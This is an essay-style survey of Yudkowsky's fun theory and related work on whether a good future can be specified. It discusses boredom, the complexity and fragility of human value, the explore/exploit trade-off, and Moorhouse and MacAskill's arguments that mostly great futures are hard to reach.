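# Fun theory: can a future worth living in be specified, and why is one so hard to imagine?

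## What fun theory claims and where it came from

Fun theory is the study of what would make a life in a very good future worth continuing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, named the subject and worked out most of it in a series of blog posts between December 2008 and January 2009. It covers both what makes a life go well, which is part of ethics, and why people find good futures so hard to picture, which is part of psychology. "Fun" here includes challenge, discovery, friendship and whatever else might give people a reason to go on living after they have solved the problems that now take up most of their effort.

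Imagine­d perfect worlds are often ones where nobody is poor or ill, nobody has to work, and everyone is kind. It is hard to tell whether you would still want to live in such a world after two hundred years, long after the relief of arriving had worn off. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun*, a summary written for novelists and futurists, gives the example of a tired and hungry peasant who hears that in heaven the streets are gold and he will never have to work again. This sounds wonderful to him, but two months later it might not be much fun. Yudkowsky advises thinking about a typical day for someone who has been there for a while, rather than the moment of hearing the good news.

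### From an essay of 2002 to the sequence

The name "fun theory" and its main questions are older than the blog posts. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Fun Theory*, asked how much fun there is in the universe, whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of things to enjoy. He was writing for transhumanists, who hope that technology will carry human lifespans and abilities far past their present limits. He was responding to their worry that a much more intelligent mind, because it generalises better, might come to see every problem as the same problem and so get bored sooner than a human would.

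His answer starts with a Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen one can have a great deal of fun working out how to solve it. Solving another scrambled cube afterwards may be relaxing, but the real fun is gone, and the player has to invent a new game to get it back. A more intelligent mind would tire even of variants that look new to a human, but it could also take up problems that no human could follow. Yudkowsky guessed that there are more of these new problems than of the old ones they replace. He admitted that he had no mathematics to prove this, and relied on a comparison between apes and humans, who find some ape-level problems dull and have far more interesting ones of their own. The comparison covers only one step up in intelligence, so it is weak support for a claim about every later step.

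Yudkowsky proposed combining novel problems with emotional involvement, because he doubted that abstract puzzles could keep anyone going for a million years. He thought a mind should care about the parts of a problem as well as the final solution, much as a person enjoys the taste, smell and chewing of a meal and not just the calories. Food itself would not be enough, because a person could eventually try every good-tasting meal. He ranked directly stimulating the brain's pleasure centre lowest of all. The essay aimed only to show that there is one kind of fun that never runs out and that people would accept on reflection. That would answer the objection that an endless life must become boring, even if some other kind of fun is better. He called the discussion "rather shaky" because it assumes that future minds keep a good part of human psychology.

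The posts of 2008–09 are much wider in scope than the essay, which looked for a single inexhaustible activity. They collect the many conditions that a good life might have to meet. *Fun Theory*, an index page on the discussion site LessWrong, which hosts the posts, dates the earliest, "Visualizing Eutopia", to 16 December 2008 and *31 Laws of Fun* to 26 January 2009. LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 posts, on subjects including challenge, bodily experience, the harm that extra options can do, and the position of humans living alongside far superior minds.

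It also distinguishes a utopia, which is a world described as perfect, from a "eutopia", which is a future that is very good to live in. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines Benjamin Franklin dropped into the early twenty-first century. Franklin might well agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened, in part because of the improvements. If so, a future that present-day readers find soothing is probably not a great advance on the present. One reader objected that Franklin might be horrified because some things in the modern world are horrifying. This is a fair objection, and Yudkowsky partly concedes it. He grants that most possible changes are for the worse and that being shocked by a change doesn't prove that it is good or bad, but the example does show that comfort at first sight is a poor test of a future.

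### The reasons for the work

Yudkowsky explained the purpose of fun theory in "The Uses of Fun (Theory)", a post of 2 January 2009. *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries* summarizes these uses as answering critics of human progress, encouraging people who work for progress, and arguing against the belief that a benevolent designer made the world. The guide to the fun theory sequence gives these reasons and one more.

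The guide's first argument for fun theory concerns motivation. Critics often treat endless boredom as a decisive objection to research on longer lives, to cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), and at times to the whole Enlightenment ideal of a better future. Pointing out a flaw in their reasoning does little for someone who still cannot think of anything to do with the extra centuries. George Orwell, among others, had remarked that authors seem unable to invent a utopia where anyone would want to live. The guide suggests that if nobody can imagine such a place, people may lose the will to work towards it, but it offers no evidence beyond the idea's plausibility.

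The religious use of the theory concerns theodicy, the defence of God's goodness despite the existence of evil. One common defence holds that a padded world would leave no room for freedom, responsibility or self-reliance, so a good God had reason to make a harder one. A critic who can offer only the padded world has no good reply. Yudkowsky grants that freedom and self-reliance matter and answers that the actual world serves them badly. An example from *31 Laws of Fun* fits this argument. In a better world, touching a hot stove might still cause a painful blister, but a moment's inattention would never permanently deprive anyone of the use of their legs. People there would still make mistakes, suffer the consequences and learn. The critic only has to describe a world that is better than this one by the defender's own standards, not the best possible world. The guide calls this a "fully general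 reply", which claims too much. The argument weakens defences that rest on the value of struggle. It has much less force against the belief that humans cannot know God's reasons, or that freedom means little unless people are able to do one another terrible harm.

In the guide, Yudkowsky applies the same standard to heaven and tells readers they would not want to go there. His target is partly a caricature. A reader who had spent two years at a Bible college commented under *31 Laws of Fun* that the Book of Revelation describes heaven only briefly and in symbols, and that the hymn-singing comes from an earlier chapter, when the apocalypse is still going on. Others answered that many people still picture an endless choir, and the popular picture is the one relevant to whether people can imagine a future they would want.

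Yudkowsky's remaining reason is that going into the details shows how much a worthwhile life requires. He argues that a flourishing life, which he calls by the Greek philosophers' word *eudaimonia*, has many separate parts. People who imagine a future without humans tend to remove a few obviously human tastes but keep curiosity, boredom with repetition and pleasure in a task well done, as if any mind would have them. The guide concludes that a galaxy shaped by something with randomly chosen goals would almost certainly be worthless, and gives this as a reason to choose the goals of artificial intelligence with great care.

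### What it would mean to specify a good future

These uses involve three different tasks, and much of the disagreement over whether anyone can "specify" a good future comes from treating them as one.

The least demanding task is to name one clear improvement on the present. That is enough for the argument against theodicy, and it was enough for the 2002 essay, whose stated aim was to show "at least one better way" for minds to exist. A patient can say that a broken leg should be set without being able to define health completely.

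A second task is to list everything that a good future needs. *31 Laws of Fun* comes closest to attempting this, though Yudkowsky says the list is incomplete. He notes that he never got round to humour, though a world without laughter would be sad. He also leaves it to the reader to satisfy all the laws at once, which may be harder than writing them down because they can conflict. For example, life should have real challenges, but people should not have to compete on one field with six billion others. It is also unclear how anyone would know that a list was complete. A reader of the post doubted that listing could work for any world complex enough to be interesting, and proposed listing only the things to keep out, on the presumption that there are fewer of them. Such a list could rule out torture and plague, but it would not help with a world that contains nothing objectionable and nothing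 worth staying for.

Another reader replied that the choice between the two lists was a false one, because a person could write down a procedure for deciding whether to include any proposed feature of a world. This third task, indirect specification, is to fix the rules or the process that will lead to a good future without describing the future itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a closely related idea "indirect normativity". Yudkowsky leans toward this approach when he suggests a world with stable rules, the same for everyone, that relies on a good initial choice of rules and has no higher power steering individual lives. PeerInfinity and colleagues give the reason in their summary of his post "Free to Optimize": people who understand the rules can improve their own futures, and human beings care about not having an outside force do it for them.

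Success or failure at one of these tasks does not imply the same at another. Someone who shows that the world would be better without crippling accidents has not shown that anyone would enjoy the two-hundredth year of a life there. A complete list of good things would leave open how much of each to have. A sound process might produce an excellent future but give nobody a picture of it to look forward to, so it would not help with the problem of motivation. If novelists cannot portray a convincing utopia, that counts against their powers of description, and perhaps against anyone's, but people living under good rules might still be able to find their way to one.

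### Theories of well-being and the three claims

What belongs on the list depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers usually sort the answers into three families. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain count, so a pill that gave you the same enjoyment as an evening of music would improve your life just as much. According to desire satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. A woman who wants her daughter to be safe is better off if the daughter is safe, and her believing it is not enough. Objective list theory holds that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life go well whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. A man who understands why the stars shine is to that extent better off, even if he never wanted to know and takes no pleasure in knowing.

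Fun theory rejects hedonism. LessWrong lists aesthetic experience, love, learning and challenge beside pleasure, and calls it a common mistake to pick one element and maximise it alone. The result reads like an objective list, but PeerInfinity's copy of the guide rests the arguments on whether, on reflection, this is what you would actually want. That is closer to a desire theory based on considered wants rather than passing ones. If people reflect carefully and still disagree, an objective list theorist can say that some of them are wrong, but it is harder to see how Yudkowsky could.

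The posts rest on three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that human value has many parts that cannot be reduced to one. The main test of this claim is philosophical argument, especially cases that hold pleasure fixed and change something else, along with an argument from how evolution shaped human motives. Surveys of what people would choose are also relevant, but how much depends on the theory of well-being. A desire theorist treats a considered choice as evidence about what is good for the chooser, while a hedonist can reply that people often want things that do not make them happier. LessWrong's page adds that a future lacking almost any one element of human value would probably be very unpleasant. That is a separate claim, because a life with twenty valuable parts could still be well worth living with nineteen.

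The second claim is that people are bad at imagining futures they would want. *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, a short summary of one of the opening posts, gives two reasons: people picture a single moment of good news rather than daily life ten years on, and they believe they ought to enjoy activities that they do not enjoy. Written utopias can show whether the failure is widespread, and polls can show whether any description of an ideal world appeals to many people. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, reports that he tried polling and that the people he discussed it with seemed to find the method "pretty goofy", a judgement he half shares. Neither kind of evidence settles the cause, because described utopias would be unattractive whether people imagine badly or there is no attractive utopia to imagine. To separate the two explanations, psychologists have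 to compare what people predict they will feel with what they later feel.

The third claim, that this failure weakens the will to work for the long run, is causal, and the anecdotal evidence is mixed. One reader of *Eutopia is Scary* wrote that the sequence had made them much happier, because until then they had assumed that everyone would die in some catastrophe. Another doubted that a fictional better world helps people who find life hard, and thought it more likely to make them unhappier with the one they have. Yudkowsky warns in *31 Laws of Fun* that picturing a much better world in concrete detail can drain a person's interest in present life, and elsewhere he recommends comparing the present with the past instead. By his account, then, a vivid picture of the future could reduce effort as well as increase it. An experiment could test the claim by asking some people to imagine a good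 future, giving others a different task, and measuring what both groups go on to do.

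## The argument that human value is complex and fragile

Fun theory's claim that human value has many parts rests mainly on an argument about where human motives came from. Yudkowsky spread the argument over a long run of posts, but it comes down to four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals leave descendants. In humans it produced many separate drives, such as hunger, lust, curiosity and affection, and not a single wish to have as many descendants as possible.
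2. People want the objects of these drives for their own sake. Couples who use contraception still want sex, and an astronomer wants to understand the stars whether or not this helps her raise children.
3. These objects differ in kind. No single quantity, whether pleasure or the number of one's descendants, can stand in for all of them.
4. Human value therefore has many parts and no short description.

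In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky writes that evolution turned "instrumental subgoals of reproduction into decontextualized unconditional emotions". An instrumental goal is something wanted as a means to something else. Eating helped human ancestors to reproduce, but their descendants want dinner without thinking about reproduction.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, human values have no short description in the technical sense that they have high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a thing. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because one line of code can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a short program. Another reference entry, also called *Complexity of value*, applies the idea to the American philosopher William Frankena's list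 of things worth wanting for themselves. It claims that nobody could write the list as one page of Python code. The list has many items, and most would need long definitions to separate the valuable forms from the worthless ones.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the objects of human drives differ in kind, and evolution alone does not establish that claim. The parts of a car have separate histories, but they may all be there to move the car. Many drives with separate origins might likewise matter only because satisfying them feels good. Yudkowsky needs another reason to think that knowledge or friendship would be worth having even if they added no pleasure, and he looks for it by imagining futures that lack one thing people value.

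### One missing part

Human value could have many parts without being fragile, since a future might lose one part and keep most of its worth. Yudkowsky argues that losing any one of certain parts would remove most of that worth, and *Value is Fragile* gives three examples.

In one case, a mind has almost everything humans value except boredom, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it forever. In another, a mind has the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done none of these things. The last case is a machine that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite know whether such a machine is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

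He claims only that more than one possible loss would ruin everything, not that every loss would. This claim is weaker than the one in LessWrong's guide and fits better with his remark about humour, since a world that is sad without laughter can still contain much of value.

Each case also combines a missing value with enough power to rebuild the universe around the values that remain. A woman who rarely gets bored still has a varied life, because meals, weather and other people change without her effort. Variety disappears only when someone or something with no reason to preserve it can arrange everything. The cases are therefore poor evidence about ordinary people with unusual tastes, but better evidence about futures under very tight control.

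The three examples also differ in how much agreement they are likely to get. Few people would see much value in a universe where nobody feels anything. The unreal discoveries and lovers are close to Robert Nozick's experience machine, on which philosophers and the public are divided. The repeated experience is the most contested, because each replay is assumed to be as good as the last for the mind that has it.

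### Boredom and the ten slot machines

In a post about boredom, Yudkowsky put boredom, sympathy and consciousness at the top of a list of the most important human qualities, though he admitted that making such a list was a fool's errand.

Only some kinds of repetition bore people. They tire of replaying one level of a video game, even if the pixels change colour slightly, but nobody wants to tire of breathing or of unchanging laws of physics. Yudkowsky suggests that people should look for novelty in the middle, between basic processes such as breathing and very general ones such as learning from evidence. A mind that counted every new shade of pixel as a new game would have endless variety by its own standard, but a human observer would see it doing the same thing forever. So even a single value such as variety has to be specified in some detail to match what people want.

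Some readers expected any intelligent mind to have boredom, because a mind that never tired of repetition would miss better options. The answer comes from the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, a standard problem in decision theory. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains it using slot machine levers that give different rewards.

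Suppose an agent has 1,000 free pulls to spend on ten machines. Nine pay out a coin 40% of the time and one pays out 80% of the time, but the agent does not know which one is better. It tries each machine 20 times, which takes 200 pulls and earns about 88 coins. By then the better machine will nearly always have the best record. The agent uses that machine for the remaining 800 pulls and collects about 640 more coins, for a total of about 728. An agent that kept rotating among all ten for the sake of variety would end up with about 440.

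The successful agent explores only to find out where the coins are. Once further testing is no longer worth a pull, it stops exploring for good, and it values the 800th pull on the same machine as much as the first. A better schedule would drop the bad machines sooner and so contain even less variety. An agent can therefore be highly capable without valuing novelty for its own sake.

Yudkowsky and Soares scale the example up to a superintelligence that has a billion galaxies and wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, without repeating any. Once the expected gain from trying another recipe was negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. It would know that a human would find this dull, but it would have no reason to care. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real system to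 want cheesecake, but they use the example to argue that an agent can explore thoroughly using only a billionth of its resources.

Unlike real environments, the slot machines never change. If their payouts drifted, the agent would have to keep testing them for as long as it played. A commenter on LessWrong's announcement of Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* made a similar objection, that efficient optimisers "do exhibit boredom" when they face largely unexplored options. Another asked whether this was like saying that they experience hunger whenever they need to eat to live. That is a good reply, because an agent can act as if it were bored without wanting variety. But the objection does narrow the conclusion, since a mind that faced rivals or surprises forever would keep doing new things, whatever its reasons, and its future might look less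 monotonous than the cheesecake example suggests.

Other readers doubted that a taste for novelty is as typical of humans as Yudkowsky claimed. Many people seem happy to win by the same method year after year, or to play the same racing game thousands of times. Yudkowsky answered that their lives only look uniform from a distance, since they don't eat the same food every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. This supports the claim that people need some variety, but it leaves open how much they need and whether everyone needs the kind that teaches them something.

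### Value as a product of factors

Yudkowsky's cases show what losing a whole part of human value might do. They offer little evidence about a future that has every part to some degree, but one or two only at a low level. The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill address this question in "No Easy Eutopia", an August 2025 essay in MacAskill's series *Better Futures*. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. They use "eutopia" more narrowly than Yudkowsky does, for a future with at least 90% of the best future's value. They argue that mostly great futures are a small target, which people are unlikely to hit without aiming at it.

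Moorhouse and MacAskill's first evidence is historical. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishments or rigid castes, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present is no exception, and point to the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery each year. Cosmopolitans see a disaster in the millions of children dying of preventable diseases, opponents of abortion in the more than 70 million abortions a year, and socialists in extreme inequality and alienated workers. These outlooks contradict one another, so they cannot all be right, but nearly all of them imply that a society can contain an enormous wrong that most of its members do not notice.

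Material abundance would not necessarily remove such wrongs. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, with no war and hardly any suffering even among animals, and then lists ways it could still go wrong. People might treat conscious digital beings as property, or give them the vote and lose control of society to them. They might fill space with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but never grow or choose anything. That would waste nearly everything if the good life needs more than pleasure, but if pleasure is all that counts, it would be wasteful to use the same resources for striving, friendship and art.

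Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how one flaw could do so much damage. In the model, the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. Their example scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because of the single score of 0.03.

Now suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each has an expected score of ½. Because the factors are independent, the expected value of their product is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32, or about 3%, compared with 50% if the value of the future were the average of the five scores. In the paper, the best feasible future in the multiplied version is the one at the 99.9th percentile, which scores about 0.48. A mostly great future then needs a score of at least 0.24, and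 by direct calculation about 1.5% of futures reach it.

The result depends heavily on the set-up, as a few variations show. The last column measures each version against its own 99.9th percentile.

| How the five scores behave | Expected value | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent, from 0 to 1 | 3% | 1.5% |
| Multiplied, all five always equal, from 0 to 1 | 17% | 13% |
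| Multiplied, independent, from 0.8 to 1 | 59% | about 98% |
| Averaged, independent, from 0 to 1 | 50% | 69% |

The assumption of independence matters because a society with wise institutions might do well on all five factors at once. If the five scores always move together, the expected value is more than five times higher, while trade-offs between the factors would lower it. The assumed range matters even more. If no factor can realistically fall below 0.8, multiplying them reduces the value only a little, so the pessimistic result comes largely from letting every factor drop to nearly zero.

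The number of factors also depends partly on how one chooses to divide them. Someone who splits happiness into joy in company and joy in solitude, and treats the two as independent, halves the model's expected value for the future without changing anything in that future. The model also leaves out suffering, since no score can go below zero. The 3% is a good illustration of how a product behaves, but not an estimate of how the future will turn out.

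The parts of a good life may not all multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone whose life is going very well apart from chronic pain or severe depression may have an overall well-being closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives. This seems plausible. The loss is larger than an average of separate scores would predict, but it is far from ruin, because a typical life is still worth having. Both this example and Yudkowsky's would fit a mixed rule in which a few parts, such as consciousness, multiply everything else and the remaining parts add up. Under that rule, losing consciousness would remove all of a life's value, while losing humour would remove only some of it.

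### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that does not depend on the toy model. They call a moral view "fussy" if, on that view, a mostly great future is very unlikely unless people deliberately aim at what is best, and "easygoing" if a wide range of futures would count as mostly great. To compare views, they measure value by gambles, so that one future is more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between it and extinction is preferable to the certainty of the other.

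They begin with views on which value grows in proportion to the resources used. A civilisation could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Using all the galaxies would not be enough either, because the best use of matter and energy may be far better than nearly every other use. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On these views, a mostly great future has to put most of the available resources to almost exactly the best use.

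This makes the common-sense utopia look almost worthless by comparison, which many people will see as a reason to reject such views. The natural alternative is to put an upper limit on value, so that a very good civilisation can get close to the maximum without spreading across the universe. Good futures then seem much easier to reach.

The essay replies that most views with a limit are fussy too. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small for diminishing returns to matter, so value is again proportional to resources in practice. To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. Even then, whether the view is fussy depends largely on how it combines good things with bad ones.

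Suppose a simple rule gives *g* star systems' worth of good things the value *g*/(*g* + 1). One star system of happy people scores one half, and no amount can score more than 1. Now suppose a civilisation fills 10²² star systems and all but one go well. If the rule applies to good and bad things separately, the good systems score almost exactly 1 and the bad one scores minus one half. The total is just under one half, so a single bad system keeps the future from being mostly great. If the bad is instead subtracted from the good before the rule is applied, the total is almost exactly 1.

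Only the version that subtracts bad from good first is easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe. A future with millions of galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, is no better than extinction, but on this version adding one pleasant star system would make it mostly great.

The essay argues persuasively that easygoing views have strange consequences, but the kind of view it favours has them too. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The essay itself calls such views fanatical, and someone who finds this ranking absurd may decide to accept the problems of an upper limit on value. The essay also considers only views that can rank every pair of futures, which leaves out anyone who thinks that two excellent futures might be incomparable.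 Being unsure which view is right doesn't settle the matter either. In one example, someone divides their confidence equally among one unlimited view and two limited ones, and all three agree on the gap in value between extinction and the best future. The common-sense utopia then scores about 53%. The essay prefers other ways of putting the views on one scale, which give the unlimited view more influence.

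Yudkowsky and "No Easy Eutopia" also mean different things by failure. Yudkowsky's example, a future of one repeated experience, is supposed to be worth almost nothing. The common-sense utopia may have only a tiny fraction of the value of the best possible future, but the paper still calls such futures "truly wonderful, in absolute terms", and its citizens would have good reason to go on living there. Even if very few futures come close to the best one, it doesn't follow that very few are worth living in.

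### The hedonist reply

Hedonists reject the argument's claim that no single quantity can stand in for all the others. They include many utilitarians and, on some readings, the British philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. They can accept everything Yudkowsky says about evolution and add that curiosity, love and play are good because they feel good. On this view, variety matters to humans because pleasures fade with repetition. The pleasure in Yudkowsky's example does not fade, so a hedonist sees nothing wrong with the billionth replay.

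*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes the human mind as having a centralised emotional system, in which satisfying one's curiosity feeds into a general sense of pleasure. If other drives feed into it too, hedonism gains some support, because pleasure begins to look like the common measure of value that the argument for complexity denies. But this would not show that people want only pleasure. A mother who wants her child to be safe does not just want to feel relieved. A hedonist can answer that this describes what she wants, not what is good for her. The two sides then disagree about what makes a life go well, and a fact about the brain will not settle that.

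*Against Against Boredom* disputes a hedonist's suggestion that, once technology can do little more to improve the human condition, people might edit boredom out of their lives. It sketches a moral theory in which an agent tries to keep as many future states as possible within reach. On this theory, getting stuck in one state, however pleasant, would be a loss somewhat like death. The post presents the theory as a toy and not quite as its author's real belief. The theory defends boredom by giving a reason to care about variety that does not depend on pleasure, but it does not defend the complexity of value, because it still proposes a single quantity to maximise.

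The future would not be safe under hedonism either. A hedonist agrees with one of Yudkowsky's three cases, that a universe without consciousness would be worthless however many discoveries its machines made. And if pleasure is all that counts and more is always better, the best future would be whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per unit of resources, copied as often as possible. That future is easy to describe but very unlikely to arise by accident, so good futures can be rare even if value is simple.

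Conversely, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that human values are complex but argues that they might still lead to a simple future. Suppose someone cares about fifty things, and one of them gives a thousand times as much value for the same resources as any of the others and never loses its appeal. With enough power, that person would devote nearly all their resources to it. Whether this applies to humans depends on how quickly they would have enough of each good, which we can't tell from the number of things they value. If variety is among the fifty, and people want it strongly enough, the future stays varied. Boredom is therefore important in Yudkowsky's picture, because it is one of the few values that count directly against filling the universe with copies of one thing.

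### What the argument assumes about morality

Moral realists believe that some facts about value hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. MacAskill says in the introduction to *Better Futures* that his series does not depend on either position. He suggests that where a realist refers to the correct moral view, an anti-realist can refer to the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. He adds that the choice between realism and anti-realism may still affect people's conclusions about how easy it is to reach a good future.

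Whether moral realism is true affects the argument from evolution. For an anti-realist, human desires are the right place to start, because value has no other source. A realist needs a further reason to believe that what humans want is a guide to what is good, and the evolutionary account makes such a reason harder to find. If people came to love novelty because it helped their ancestors reproduce, that love might be an accident, and the moral truth might be simple enough to state briefly. Plenty of realists believe in many separate goods, but they need to defend that belief by thinking about the goods themselves.

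Anti-realists face their own difficulty, because reflection might simplify the many tangled desires people start with. After long reflection, a person could conclude that most of what she valued mattered only for the happiness it brought. *Complexity of value* concedes that nobody can establish the thesis definitely without first settling on a theory such as reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree.

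Yudkowsky's strongest conclusion, that a future not shaped by human values will contain almost nothing of worth, also assumes that other minds would not come to share those values by themselves. In the supplement's reply to the question *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a machine that makes titanium cubes forever was never trying to work out how to have fun, so it has not got the answer wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the machine to a human offered a pill that would make her care about nothing but cubes. She can predict that she would be glad afterwards to have taken it, but this gives her no reason to take it. The machine has as little reason to take a pill for happiness or curiosity.

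A moral realist can agree with all of this if she thinks someone can know what is good without being moved by it. She has to disagree if she thinks any sufficiently rational mind would discover the moral truth and act on it, since such a mind would acquire the right values without anyone passing them on. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers a version of the hope that people with power would do this.

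Some readers find this conclusion parochial, and ask why the galaxy should not belong to minds with interests very different from ours. In *Value is Fragile* Yudkowsky says he would welcome a civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand. But he argues that the wish for a strange and wonderful universe is itself a human wish, which a machine that wants only paperclips does not have. This is a good reply to anyone who would be dismayed by a universe full of paperclips. It has less force against someone who thinks that satisfying any desire is good, including the paperclip maker's.

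## What a life worth continuing would have to contain

If human value has many parts, a description of a good future has to cover more than happiness. Yudkowsky's posts propose conditions a life would have to meet for someone to want to continue it. The conditions concern what people do all day, who they do it with, whether anything is left to learn, whether life keeps improving, and how much choice is good for people. He argues for most of them from examples and from how human ancestors lived, with little experimental evidence.

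### Work worth doing

Yudkowsky responds to an old prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games by pointing out that games are full of tasks that take effort. If players only wanted gold and points, they would be happiest with a program that played the hard parts for them, and ultimately with a screen that displayed a victory message forever. Hardly anyone wants that game, which suggests that effort is part of what players enjoy. *31 Laws of Fun* therefore recommends replacing drudgery with better challenges, and warns against eliminating work altogether.

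Yudkowsky also distinguishes goals worth achieving from goals worth pursuing. Suppose you have spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, making friends and learning new skills along the way, and an alien offers you the cure for thirty dollars. You should take it at once, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun you were having. But a goal like this is finished once you reach it. He thinks a very long life also needs activities that are valuable while you do them, such as a race in which the other runners are real, you might lose, and you run on your own strength. He says little more to someone who would be content to lie back and feel bliss than that he would not want to become that kind of creature.

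Living by your own strength is a separate condition. *Seq Rerun Living By Your Own Strength*, a summary of one of Yudkowsky's posts, contrasts hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, with modern people, who depend on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. Yudkowsky accepts that civilisation now needs specialists, but he thinks a richer one could reverse the trend. A reader of the summary asked whether anyone would really prefer making their own tools to buying good ones and concentrating on what they wanted to learn. The objection is strong when the tool is only a means, since a violinist who had to make her own strings would have less time to play. The condition is easier to accept if it covers only the skills a person cares about.

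In *Sensual Experience*, Yudkowsky compares running from a tiger on the savanna with pressing a key to run from a tiger on a screen. He thinks the computer tiger is less exciting because it engages much less of your brain, not because it is unreal. The screen fills only part of your vision, and you feel no wind, change of balance or muscle strain. He finds the same lack of sensation in computer programming, though it can use any amount of talent. One remedy is to live in surroundings that suit the senses people already have. Another, if anyone learned to alter brains safely, would be to add new senses and make programming as vivid as riding a motorcycle. He is wary of this because a strong sensation can make a worthless activity absorbing, such as eating thousands of nearly identical potato chips.

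One reader of the post doubted that complexity has much to do with enjoyment. He thought people enjoy whatever resembles a problem that would have raised their ancestors' status, and cited experiments in which people find it easier to catch under-age drinkers than to solve an equally complex puzzle in abstract symbols. His view fits Yudkowsky's claim that brains suit some environments better than others. It is also a reason not to measure fun by how much of the brain is busy, since a simple activity that resembles an ancestral problem might be more enjoyable than a complex one that doesn't.

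Yudkowsky also wants what people do to have lasting consequences. He thinks that playing a series of excellent video games would not make a life story. A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* objected that Yudkowsky seemed to assume nothing could carry over from one virtual experience to the next, although players can discuss what happened and learn from it. *Fun Theory in EverQuest*, a former player's 2018 essay about an online role-playing game, supports the reader. The player remembers the game with a longing he feels for no other phase of his life, and says that a character's death could undo hours of work and really hurt. An event in a game can evidently matter to someone if it changes what happens to them afterwards.

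### Other people

Other minds are among the most complicated things people deal with, and Yudkowsky thinks we deal with them in a special way, by feeling some of what the other person feels. A future in which nobody needed anyone else would be simpler, and in his view worse. His example is an artificially perfect romantic partner, whom you would presumably never have to understand or forgive. Similarly, the EverQuest player chose a character that could succeed alone, and later wished he had picked one that was practically useless outside a group.

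The size of the group matters too. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar calculated that human groups are naturally limited to about 150 people, and Yudkowsky puts the typical ancestral band at around 50. In a band that size, many people can be the best at something and anyone might sway a decision, but almost nobody can do either among billions. Yudkowsky observes in *Dunbar's Function* that people still argue about national politics as intensely as if they could persuade the whole tribe. They also can't leave with their more sensible friends, as foragers could, because a modern livelihood depends on expensive equipment and a network of contacts.

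Small groups have drawbacks that he says less about. If one person in 10,000 shares your passion for medieval clocks, the chance of finding another enthusiast in a band of 50 is about half of one percent, while a city of a million has about a hundred. EverQuest combined small groups with a larger population fairly well. Around 2,000 people shared a server and played in groups of at most six, or about fifty for a large raid. Anyone who disliked a group could leave and join another.

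### Whether fun can run out

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man called Peer lives as a computer simulation and has carved 162,329 table legs. He can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He had already written more than three hundred comic operas, proved new results in mathematics and spent 67 years studying the brain. Yudkowsky found the passage horrifying, and in *Complex Novelty* he asks whether a very long life has to end up like this. The question is still worth asking, although one reader pointed out that Peer has not necessarily run out of better things to do, because in the novel his own software changes his interests at random.

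Yudkowsky complains that the last table leg taught Peer nothing he had not learned from the others. *In Praise of Boredom* defines novelty roughly as having something to learn that earlier insights do not cover. He returns to the Rubik's Cube of his 2002 essay to explain how a player uses up novelty. The first cube teaches general ideas, such as that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. A bigger cube teaches much less because the same ideas solve it.

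He still says that a growing mind gains more problems than it loses, but he now adds that the fun ones lie between the trivial and the impossible. Fun need not run out if new problems arrive fast enough. Whether they do depends on both minds and problems.

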